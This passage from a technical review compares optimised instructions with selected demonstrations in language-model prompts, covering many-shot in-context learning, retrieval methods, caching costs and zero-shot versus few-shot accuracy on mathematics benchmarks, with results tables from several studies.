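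The best demonstrations often gave the model a procedure to copy. One task, web of lies, gives a chain of statements such as "Antwan says Maybelle tells the truth" and asks whether the last speaker is truthful. A demonstration that worked through the chain one person at a time raised accuracy from 55% to 97%. Wan and colleagues found that models followed such a template better than an instruction that described the same steps. On a sarcasm task, where step-by-step reasoning is known not to help, the best demonstrations gave the answer immediately, and models did the same even when instructed to reason step by step.

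Some optimised instructions worked because they contained examples. For a task about the order of adjectives, ProTeGi produced an instruction that listed the order and then worked through several validation questions. The full instruction scored 84.5%, the examples alone scored 80.5%, and the instruction without the examples scored 71.0%.

Wan and colleagues also found a larger gap between validation and test scores for optimised instructions than for optimised demonstrations. On MMLU, where the validation sets were small, optimising instructions raised validation accuracy as much or nearly as much as optimising demonstrations, but much of that gain disappeared on new questions.

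### Tasks with many rules

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues reached similar conclusions using MIPRO, with one exception. They ran Llama 3 8B on seven tasks, and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the instructions. The table gives test scores for the best method of each kind, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Unoptimised | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic with nested negation) | 69.1 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
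| HotPotQA (questions that need two articles) | 36.1 | 39.3 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| HoVer (finding evidence about claims) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| HotPotQA Conditional (format depends on the answer) | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris (naming flowers from measurements) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris, with a label misspelt in the prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart Disease (diagnosis from patient data) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

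Demonstrations did better than instructions on six of the seven tasks, though only slightly on ScoNe and the misspelt version of Iris. On ScoNe, the simplest search for demonstrations scored 75.4, just below the best instruction.

The exception is HotPotQA Conditional, a task designed to test whether instructions matter more when there are many rules. The required format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date, a place or something else, and a few demonstrations cannot easily show every case. The starting instruction stated these rules, and optimising it helped more than optimising the demonstrations. Optimising both helped most.

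The large gains on Iris and Heart Disease are weaker evidence about detailed instructions. On Iris, a few simple rules about the measurements can separate nearly all the flowers, but the starting instruction did not include them and the optimisers did not find them. Demonstrations were therefore compared with instructions that lacked the most useful information. On Heart Disease, the unoptimised program got 26.8% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, far below guessing, so demonstrations may also have corrected a systematic problem such as a bias towards one answer.

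Iris also shows that optimised demonstrations can't always make up for a faulty instruction. The researchers initially misspelled the label "versicolor" as "versicolour". The best demonstrations scored 58.7% with this error and 94.1% with the correct spelling, possibly because the method keeps only successful runs. If the model copied the misspelling, few runs on that flower would have succeeded, leaving few demonstrations of it.

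### When the model already knows the task

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with EASE?*, studied how the value of choosing demonstrations changes as a model learns a task. Their method, EASE, looks for one ordered set of demonstrations to use with every query. A small network predicts how well each ordered set will do, and EASE next tests the set with the highest value of

predicted score + ν × uncertainty

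where ν controls how often it tries sets it knows little about. On 19 language tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, EASE was best or joint best on 17. The main tests used no instruction and reported accuracy on the same validation data that guided the search, so they probably overstate the gains.

In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model, on three of the tasks. EASE at first beat the best of many random sets of examples by about 3 to 10 points, but this advantage shrank to zero as fine-tuning continued. Choosing examples evidently mattered less once the model had learned the task. A detailed instruction could have a similar effect by supplying the same knowledge in the prompt, although the experiment did not test this.

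Letting EASE choose an instruction as well as demonstrations raised accuracy on most tasks. On a task where the model had to pick out the second letter of a word, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 100%, as a short instruction made the rule clear when well-chosen demonstrations had not. On a task that used the hidden formula y = ax + b, adding an instruction lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 45.0%, with a large margin of error. The language model that proposed the instructions may not have worked out the formula.

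### Better instruction optimisers

Early instruction optimisers were easy to beat. *InstructEval* (Ajith et al., 2023) compared seven ways of choosing instructions, using 13 open models. Hand-written instructions, and simple ones that did not describe the task, often did better than instructions a model had induced from examples. Wan and colleagues found something similar on BIG-Bench Hard, where instructions inferred by a model averaged 56.7% with PaLM 2, compared with 60.3% for "Let's think step by step". The inferred instructions described the tasks better, but often led the model to answer without reasoning first.

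GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a newer optimiser, changes only the instructions. It runs a program with the current prompt and gives a language model a record of the reasoning, outputs, scores and written comments on errors. The model works out what went wrong and revises the instruction. GEPA keeps the revision if it does better on a small batch of examples, then scores it on validation data.

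GEPA picks the instruction to revise from those that do best on at least one validation example, rather than always taking the one with the best average. It drops any that another instruction matches or beats on every example, then chooses among the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more examples. This preserves a useful idea even if the instruction containing it does poorly on other examples.

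Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, the current version of MIPRO. These are the results for GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Task | Unoptimised | MIPROv2, instructions only | MIPROv2, both | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 47.8 | 52.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private details) | 78.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
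| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA was best on every task. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, it averaged 54.9, compared with 47.8 for MIPROv2 and 45.2 without optimisation.

GEPA received written comments on errors while MIPROv2 had only scores, so GEPA's lead does not show that instructions are worth more than demonstrations. The two versions of MIPROv2 make a fairer comparison. Optimising demonstrations as well as instructions raised the average score by 1.5 points, but all of this gain came from HotpotQA. On the other five tasks, optimising instructions alone averaged 61.0 and optimising both averaged 58.8. Demonstrations added much less here than in MIPRO's original tests with Llama 3 8B.

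Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's results to both its design and models' improved ability to follow instructions and reflect on mistakes. GEPA's instructions explained how to do the task. One instruction for HotpotQA was to look for what the first search had missed and not to repeat the question. It also included short illustrations, such as searching for the population of the Madeira archipelago when the first result covered only one parish. Nobody tested whether adding well-chosen demonstrations would have improved GEPA's prompts further.

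GEPA also did well in later studies. *SecureForge* (2026), a study of code security, reports that GEPA reduced vulnerabilities in generated code more than MIPRO did. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the gain came from instructions about format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals.

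### Turning many examples into a cheat sheet

Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, tested a simpler way to turn examples into words. They showed GPT-4.1 100 or 150 demonstrations with reasoning and asked it to write a cheat sheet that would help with the difficult ones. They then gave the model the cheat sheet and each new question, without the full set of demonstrations. These are averages over eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard:

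| Prompt | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 random demonstrations | 87.1 | 2,334 |
| 8 demonstrations chosen by BM25 | 86.9 | 2,024 |
| 8 demonstrations chosen by cosine similarity | 89.1 | 2,294 |
| 8 demonstrations chosen to cover the query | 89.0 | 2,329 |
| Cheat sheet | 90.0 | 2,036 |
| 100 or 150 demonstrations | 91.0 | 42,461 |

The cheat sheet kept about three-quarters of the gain from using many demonstrations while using a twentieth of the input. It also beat the best retrieval method, but by only 0.9 points, or about seven of the 787 test questions.

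The cheat-sheet prompts still contained two demonstrations to show the answer format. The eight tasks also favoured the method, because Honda and colleagues had selected tasks where using many demonstrations beat using eight by more than a percentage point in a first test, which meant there was something useful to summarise.

The method did poorly on Disambiguation QA, where the model must identify what a pronoun refers to, or answer "ambiguous" if the sentence leaves it unclear. In a sentence about a meeting with a director, common sense suggests that "their office" is the director's, but the correct answer is "ambiguous". The cheat sheet encouraged the model to use such knowledge. Honda and colleagues replaced that part with an instruction not to rely on common sense, which raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%. The demonstrations had contained the rule, but GPT-4.1 had failed to state it.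 A person reading the cheat sheet could find and correct the mistake, which would be much harder with a list of 150 examples.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Automated Instruction Revision (AIR)* (Bilyk, Getmanskyi and Firman, April 2026) compared instruction optimisation with retrieved examples on five tasks, using GPT-4.1 Mini. In AIR, the paper's own method, a model writes "if … then" rules from contrasting examples and merges them into one instruction.

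| Task | Original instruction | With retrieved examples | MIPROv2 | GEPA | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer requests with reassigned labels | 0.0 | 9.4 | 31.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| Questions about a little-known play | 42.1 | 81.7 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 42.1 |
| Extracting data from campaign-finance records | 36.5 | 55.1 | 42.3 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| Finding personal information | 17.6 | 35.1 | 64.9 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
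| Putting financial events in order | 45.0 | 51.7 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 51.7 |

The biggest differences fit the theory that instructions can replace examples better for some kinds of information than for others. In the first task, the researchers took customers' messages to eight companies, removed the companies' names and swapped their labels, so the model's ordinary knowledge always led to wrong answers. One instruction can list all eight swaps and cover every query, but an example shows only one swap. In the second task, the model answered questions about Alice Gerstenberg's play *Ever Young* without seeing the text. Retrieved examples supplied facts about the plot, and a better instruction could add little unless it contained those facts.

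The retrieval method was probably weaker than it could have been. According to the token counts, it added only about 35 tokens to each customer request, roughly enough for one short example, while GEPA's prompts averaged nearly 2,900 tokens. GEPA and AIR also used a stronger model, GPT-5, to write instructions. The test sets had 30 to 78 questions, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, but the differences on the first two tasks are too large for chance to explain.

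*Prompt2Skill* (2026) gives more tentative evidence on how many demonstrations to include. With Qwen3 8B and plain prompts, four demonstrations raised accuracy on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension task, from 70.5% to 79.0%. With an optimised written guide, the score on SearchQA, another question-answering task, was 60.9% with four demonstrations and 61.1% with one. These results are consistent with diminishing returns, but the two comparisons use different tasks and different numbers of demonstrations.

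### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that the two groups used different kinds of demonstrations. Srivastava and colleagues mostly used inputs with short answers, while Wan and colleagues also included a full chain of reasoning. Two demonstrations with the same answer can teach very different procedures if their reasoning differs, so we should expect the choice of demonstrations to matter more in Wan and colleagues' tests.

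How the examples are chosen also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that when chat models had an instruction, examples similar to the query hardly beat random ones. With PaLM 2, Wan and colleagues also found little benefit from similarity. Their gains came from trying many sets of examples and keeping the one that produced the most correct answers. A search like this can find examples that show a useful procedure even if they look nothing like the query.

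Many of the instructions were also poor substitutes for a description by someone who knew the task. "Let's think step by step" contains no information about the task, and the optimisers could not always infer missing rules from data. The 2024 results therefore show that demonstrations often beat the instructions that programs could write at the time, but they are weaker evidence that demonstrations would beat a careful explanation of TREC's labels.

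Models have changed too. PaLM 2 and Llama 3 8B gained much more from optimised demonstrations than GPT-4.1 Mini did on most of GEPA's tasks. The tasks and optimisers also differed, so this doesn't prove that newer models need demonstrations less.

Differences in budget are harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues tested 32 prompts, which took 1,600 runs on a typical BIG-Bench Hard task with 50 validation questions. GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs per task with Qwen3 8B. MIPRO's original tests allowed the equivalent of 20 to 50 passes through the training data, or 10,000 to 25,000 runs on tasks with 500 training examples. GEPA therefore did not need an unusually large number of runs to succeed, but each of its runs provided more information than a score.

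### Dividing the effort

If someone knows the rules of a task, it is best to start by writing them down. This is quick, and even good optimisers can fail to discover the rules. NICE can then help show whether choosing similar examples is worthwhile.

If labelled data are available but nobody can state the rules, a cheat sheet or an optimiser such as GEPA may find them. A person should read the result, because a mistaken rule will affect every query.

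For problems that need several steps of reasoning, testing a few dozen sets of worked solutions is also worthwhile. When Wan and colleagues divided 32 tests between instructions and demonstrations, every split they tried did better than using all 32 on either one alone. The best split did about as well as a search with twice as many tests.

The best prompt also depends on the model. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) ranked five models from 2024 on eight tasks before and after optimising each model's instructions. The two rankings had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Someone who compares models with a single prompt may therefore choose the wrong model. But instructions written for one model can work well on another. Those that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B averaged 62.0 on GPT-4.1 Mini, not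 far below the 65.2 for instructions written for GPT-4.1 Mini.

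## Does selection matter when hundreds of examples fit in the prompt?

Choosing demonstrations usually matters less when a prompt holds hundreds of them. On BANKING77, a dataset of customer requests, retrieving similar demonstrations raised accuracy by 51.5 points when the prompt held one, but by only 4.9 points when it held 1,500. Retrieval still has a clear advantage on some tasks, such as translation, and very long prompts are expensive and sometimes lower accuracy. Most of these experiments used a short instruction or none, so they mainly show the effect of adding demonstrations rather than describing the task better.

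### Why a long prompt leaves less to choose

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a labelled TREC question averages 22.7 tokens, so GPT-3's 2,048-token window could hold about 90 of them. TREC's whole training set of 5,452 questions takes up about 124,000 tokens, or 6% of the 2-million-token window of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the prompt includes the whole set, the only remaining choice is the order of the examples.

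Choosing examples becomes less important well before the prompt holds hundreds of them. If 1% of the pool would help with a particular query, eight random examples have an 8% chance of including at least one that helps, 100 have a 63% chance, and 500 have a 99% chance.

A detailed instruction also reduces the value of selecting examples, but it does so by stating the missing information directly, which requires the writer to know it. A prompt with hundreds of examples can convey conventions that nobody has written down, but it uses thousands of tokens.

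In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of demonstrations in Gemini 1.5's prompt. The model did better than it did with a few demonstrations, on both classification and generation tasks. They picked the demonstrations at random, so the results don't show whether a better choice would have helped.

### From one demonstration to two thousand

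Bertsch and colleagues compared random selection with retrieval by BM25, which matches keywords, and by BERTScore-Recall, the token-by-token matching that Gupta and colleagues used. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B, with a window of 4,096 tokens, and for a version trained further to handle 80,000. Each prompt held as many demonstrations as possible, up to 2,000. TREC-fine uses the same questions as TREC but with 50 narrower labels, and NLU contains requests to a digital assistant.

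| Dataset (labels) | Demonstrations, short window | Random | BM25 | Demonstrations, long window | Random | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (6) | 140 | 80.5 | 85.6 | 2,000 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
| TREC-fine (50) | 131 | 61.4 | 78.8 | 2,000 | 77.2 | 81.4 |
| NLU (68) | 162 | 76.9 | 88.4 | 2,000 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| BANKING77 (77) | 100 | 56.4 | 92.4 | 1,750 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| CLINC150 (151) | 145 | 60.9 | 87.6 | 2,000 | 89.3 | 93.8 |

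BM25's lead shrank on every dataset. It had ranged from 5 to 36 points and fell to between 3 and 5. Each dataset had only 250 test queries, so the smallest remaining leads amount to six or seven answers. Even so, 100 retrieved examples did better on BANKING77 than 1,750 random ones.

Some of this convergence occurs because BM25 fills the rest of the prompt at random once it runs out of candidates that share a significant word with the query. The two retrieval methods also became almost indistinguishable from each other in long prompts.

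Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model also does its own retrieval, drawing on the demonstrations in the prompt that are most relevant to the query. To test this, they blocked most of the connections between demonstrations, so that each could draw only on nearby ones and on a block at the start, while the query could still draw on all of them. On BANKING77, blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to recover 95% of normal performance. This fits the retrieval explanation, because the model evidently did not need to combine all the demonstrations into a general rule first.

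Order also mattered less with more demonstrations. Reshuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many predictions as reshuffling ten. But an extreme order could still hurt accuracy, which fell by 25.7 points when the researchers grouped 1,169 CLINC150 demonstrations by label.

Two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, levelled off fairly early on CLINC150. Part of their improvement came from giving fewer invalid labels, and a list of labels in the instruction might have had the same effect.

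### Eighteen datasets and four ways of choosing

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, reached a stronger conclusion. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on six datasets for translation, three for summarisation, four for reasoning and five for classification. Their main comparison used 64 examples per prompt. They compared random selection with choosing examples similar to the query, choosing varied examples, choosing only hard examples, and ordering examples from easy to hard.

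Only 18 of the 216 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain over random selection. Thirteen of those were among the 60 classification comparisons. The other five were among the remaining 156, about as many as chance alone would produce.

The small pools explain some of this. The reasoning datasets had only 100 to 150 examples each, so 64 demonstrations used about half the pool, and any two methods would have chosen many of the same examples. The translation and summarisation results also rest on three runs each, which could easily miss a small gain. The study is good evidence that selection adds little when the pool is small, but weaker evidence about pools of many thousands.

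For most of these datasets, Baek and colleagues had too few examples to fill much of the context window, so they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 3,000 new demonstrations per task and kept the half that it rated highest. Adding these raised the model's average score on translation, reasoning and classification from 0.574 to 0.601. They report this as an improvement of about 5%, which is 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. The best selection method for each dataset, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.586. The generated demonstrations did worse than the original ones when used alone.

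### Tasks where retrieval stays ahead

*Refract ICL* (Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieval could still beat random selection with as many as 2,000 demonstrations. The paper tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on ATIS, where the model labels the details in air-travel requests, and on BC5CDR, where it finds chemicals and diseases in medical texts. It also reports scores for smaller numbers of demonstrations. The table compares random selection with retrieval by TF-IDF similarity. Scores run from 0 to 1.

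| Task | 1 random | 1 retrieved | 10 random | 10 retrieved | 100 random | 100 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUNTFACT (two labels) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| ATIS (labelling details) | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| XML-MT (English to Japanese) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Retrieval's lead almost disappeared on the two-label task but was still 0.12 on translation. A hundred random sentences are enough to show what two labels mean, but they contain few of the words and phrases needed to translate a new sentence.

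Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 demonstrations. Random examples worked nearly as well as similar ones, or better, on logical inference, school mathematics and MetaTool, where the model picks a software tool for a request. On TREC-fine, similar examples were still ahead at 200 demonstrations, but accuracy with similar examples had hardly changed since 50, while accuracy with random ones was still rising.

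The instructions may account for some of the difference between these tasks. The MetaTool prompt described what each tool does, while the TREC-fine prompt listed all 50 labels, including "Other Entity" and "Equivalent Term", without explaining any of them. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that explaining the labels would have closed the gap.

A few well-chosen examples can also beat a hundred or more. *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025) reports that four examples picked by a trained retriever scored 78.2% on GeoQuery's questions about US geography. Simply using more examples gave 63.2% with 100 and 62.5% with 150.

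### When more demonstrations lower accuracy

Retrieval for every query is slow with long prompts, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, looked for one good set to use with all queries. They trained a small model on the task and recorded how each example would change it. They then chose a set whose average effect was close to that of the whole pool. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5 72B:

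| Task | 128 random | 128 chosen | 1,024 random | 1,024 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 61.6 | 77.3 | 55.1 | 58.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 86.6 | 87.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| Break (splitting a question into steps) | 36.7 | 37.1 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
| SMCalFlow (turning requests into programs) | 38.2 | 40.2 | 52.7 | 52.8 |

On three of the four tasks, choosing demonstrations mattered less when the prompt contained 1,024 of them. But on MNLI and HellaSwag, accuracy was also lower with the larger prompts. On MNLI, accuracy with 1,024 random examples was 22 points lower than with 128 chosen ones. The two tasks with structured answers improved with more demonstrations, probably because each additional demonstration shows more of the output schema.

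Other studies also report declines. In *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B was tested on QNLI, a task with two possible answers. It scored 54.1% with eight demonstrations, 78.0% with 256 and 66.7% with 1,024. With none it scored 20.3%, far below chance, so it was probably not answering in the expected format. Some of the benefit of the demonstrations may therefore have come from showing a format that a sentence could have described.

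Honda and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did no better with 250 or 400 demonstrations than with eight on two sets of mathematics problems and on difficult science questions. The longer prompts led to more formatting errors. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that translation into languages with little written text improved more slowly after about 16,000 to 66,000 tokens of demonstrations, although the models could accept a million.

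Length alone can reduce accuracy. When Baek and colleagues ran out of new examples, they lengthened prompts by repeating the same ones, and scores generally began to fall once the prompt filled more than a quarter of the context window. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) also found that enough padding could make accuracy lower than with no demonstrations.

### Demonstrations with reasoning

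For problems that need several steps, choosing examples similar to the question can reduce accuracy. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to 128 demonstrations, each with a full chain of thought, and compared the most similar examples with the least similar. Similar examples worked better on BANKING77. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, they did worse than the least similar examples or an unselected set. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so a similar worked solution may lead the model to use the wrong method.

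Reasoning models benefited more from long prompts than other models. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy on geometry from 66.2% to 73.1%, while Llama 3.3 70B sometimes got worse at mathematics with more demonstrations. The order of demonstrations also mattered more in longer prompts for these problems, the opposite of what Bertsch and colleagues found for classification. Random selection from a large pool therefore doesn't remove the need to test different prompts on reasoning tasks.

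### What a long prompt costs

A model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the work of reading a new prompt grows roughly with the square of its length. If every query uses the same demonstrations, the program can store the results of reading them once, which is called caching. With c stored tokens and t new ones, the remaining work is roughly proportional to

c × t + t²

Retrieving a new set of examples for every query makes caching impossible. Golchin and colleagues proposed a compromise that combines a large, cached random set with the 20 examples most similar to the query. The table shows the formula's results for 27-token demonstrations, about the average length in BANKING77, and a 20-token query.

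| Demonstrations | Stored tokens | New tokens | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 similar | 0 | 5,420 | 29.4 million |
| 180 random and 20 similar | 4,860 | 560 | 3.0 million |
| 200 random | 5,400 | 20 | 0.11 million |
| 8 similar | 0 | 236 | 0.06 million |

The compromise takes about a tenth of the work of retrieving all 200 examples. In Golchin and colleagues' tests, it matched similarity selection on the tasks where similarity selection did best, and beat it on some others. Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that adding four retrieved examples to a fixed set of 128 helped on most datasets.

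Eight retrieved examples take even less compute, and they don't require a large cache. Cached tokens take up memory, and Ou and colleagues ran out with 1,024 demonstrations on five of the seven tasks they tried with Qwen2.5 7B. Worked solutions can take up much more memory because they are longer. One of Chung and colleagues' geometry demonstrations is about 30 times as long as a BANKING77 example. Selection can therefore be worthwhile even when it doesn't raise accuracy, if it allows a much shorter prompt.

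### Have researchers separated the two causes?

To tell whether a long prompt or a good instruction makes selection unnecessary, one has to know what the instructions contained:

| Study | Information about the task, apart from the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Bertsch and colleagues | No instruction, but the program blocked invalid labels |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues, open models | No instruction |
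| Baek and colleagues | The task and answer format; for classification, label names appeared only in the demonstrations |
| Golchin and colleagues | The task, with every label for classification and a description of each tool for MetaTool |

The first row shows that adding demonstrations can reduce the value of selection even without an instruction. Because invalid labels were blocked, BM25's large lead in short prompts cannot be explained by the model inventing label names when given random examples.

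It is less clear whether a detailed instruction would remove the remaining lead. Retrieval kept its advantage in long prompts when Wu and colleagues briefly explained every label in their moderation task, but they did not repeat the test without the explanations. No experiment appears to have varied both the instruction and the number of demonstrations. Srivastava and colleagues varied the instruction, but their main tests used only four demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues tested different numbers of demonstrations without any instruction.

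## Do current models still need examples?

Instruction-tuned models from 2024 mostly do as well on school mathematics with no demonstrations as with several, provided the scoring program can extract their answers. Choosing demonstrations therefore can't help much on these problems, although a bad choice can lower accuracy. On some other tasks, demonstrations still raise accuracy by ten points or more, even for models from 2025 and 2026. In most of those tests, the instruction was short and left out something that the demonstrations showed.

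A prompt writer can leave demonstrations out, so a selection method has to do better than no demonstrations as well as better than random selection. If random demonstrations lower accuracy by six points, a method that beats them by five still leaves accuracy one point lower than using none.

### Mathematics problems with and without examples

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose solutions put the final answer after four hash signs. Mathstral 7B specialises in mathematics, while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are general instruction-tuned models. Qwen is stronger than Llama at reasoning.

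The researchers gave each model the bare problem, the problem with "Let's think step by step", or the problem after 1 to 16 randomly selected demonstrations. Some demonstrations contained the dataset's own solutions. Others contained solutions the model wrote, which the researchers kept only if the final answer was right. The table shows the best score with demonstrations, regardless of how many were used.

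| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare problem | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Demonstrations with the dataset's solutions | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Demonstrations with the model's own solutions | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| The same, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Using the dataset's solutions as demonstrations lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points compared with giving the problem alone, and Qwen's by only 1 point. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen scored at most 83.4 with these demonstrations, which would be a loss of 5 points, but their results table lists an 87.6 for Qwen with them.

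Llama gained 13 points when the dataset's solutions were used as demonstrations, because without them it often answered before working anything out. In one problem about mixing fruit drinks, it began with "16 liters", then reached the correct total of 15, and finally went back to 16. The demonstrations got it to reason first, but so did the instruction "Let's think step by step", which raised its score by 14 points. The best demonstrations added another 3 points.

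Mathstral scored over 9 points higher when the demonstrations were its own solutions rather than the dataset's, so the harm came from the kind of demonstration, not from having demonstrations. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating an unfamiliar style and format distracts a model from the problem. The dataset's solutions are also brief, so a model that copies them may reason less. Wan and colleagues found large gains from searching for good demonstrations, and they also used solutions that the model had produced.

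The choice of demonstrations still mattered a great deal for Mathstral, but even the best kind only brought its score back to roughly what it was with none. All three models are small and date from 2024. The researchers chose every set of demonstrations at random, so they didn't test whether a selection method would have done better.

### Finding the answer in the output

Demonstrations can seem to improve a model's mathematics when they only make its answers easier to find. Pushkin and colleagues scored the same solutions in two ways. One was a rule that looked for a number after four hash signs. The other was to ask the model to state its final answer as a single number. These are the results for Qwen with the dataset's solutions:

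| Demonstrations | Correct by the rule | No valid answer by the rule | Correct when asked | Correct by the rule, with a format instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86.9 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 87.6 | 82.5 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 16.1 | 86.4 | 82.5 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 84.5 | 81.1 |

Qwen solved about 85% of the problems whether it was given 1 demonstration or 16. Its score under the rule rose by 78 points over that range only because the extra demonstrations taught it to write the hash signs. One demonstration with an instruction about the answer format did slightly better than 16 demonstrations without the instruction. This is one of the clearest cases of an instruction replacing demonstrations.

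However, Qwen seems to have solved fewer problems when it had to follow the format. When the researchers scored it by asking for its final answer, which doesn't depend on the hash signs, its score with one demonstration was 86.9 without the format instruction and 83.4 with it. Someone who needs only the number may do better to let the model write freely and ask for the number afterwards.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that a scoring fault had made the zero-shot scores too low. Their prompts told models to put the final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box. Two widely used scoring programs ignored the box and took the last number in the output, so they marked some correct answers wrong. The demonstrations in few-shot prompts ended with "So the answer is …", which the programs could read. Few-shot prompting therefore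 looked better, but zero-shot prompting scored higher once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring.

They also tested which part of a demonstration had helped under the faulty scoring. Demonstrations still helped somewhat when "xxx" replaced the question and solution, leaving only the closing phrase. When "xxx" replaced that phrase too, accuracy fell to the zero-shot level.

Older models showed signs of this. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) describes a test in which demonstrations about common sense helped a model with arithmetic, substantially when both tasks were multiple-choice and much less when the arithmetic task required a number. In both cases, "Let's think step by step" worked better than the mismatched demonstrations.

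### Do selected examples beat none?

With the scoring corrected, Cheng and colleagues compared prompts containing no examples with prompts containing eight, chosen by several methods. These methods included random selection, choosing solutions with many steps, and choosing varied sets with a determinantal point process. The researchers tested the prompts on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. Every prompt included the instruction to reason step by step.

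For most of the recent models, including Qwen2.5 72B, prompts with selected demonstrations did no better than prompts with none. Varying the number of demonstrations for two Qwen2.5 models occasionally improved GSM8K scores, but only by about 0.2 points, or two or three problems out of 1,319. On MATH, nearly every combination did worse than the zero-shot prompt. This is strong evidence that choosing worked solutions from the dataset does not help these models.

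Weaker models still benefited from demonstrations. Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and the small Llama 3.2 1B all gained significantly, whereas Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without them. A newer model with 1.5 billion weights therefore needed demonstrations less than older models several times its size. Cheng and colleagues think that recent models have seen so many worked solutions in training that they learn nothing from a few more.

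Demonstrations generally worked a little better when the researchers replaced the dataset's solutions with ones written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, or by Qwen2.5-Max, a larger model. These demonstrations occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt, as when Qwen2.5 72B received six of Qwen2.5-Max's solutions on MATH.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore demonstrations. When they replaced half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX", accuracy hardly changed in most cases. But another of their results counts against this conclusion. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 problems wrong with no demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. Adding the demonstrations corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong, which together is about one in seven problems.

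Much of this may be chance, since any change to a prompt can change how a long solution unfolds. Still, always picking the better of these two prompts for each problem would raise accuracy from 86% to 93%. The selection methods fell far short of that upper limit.

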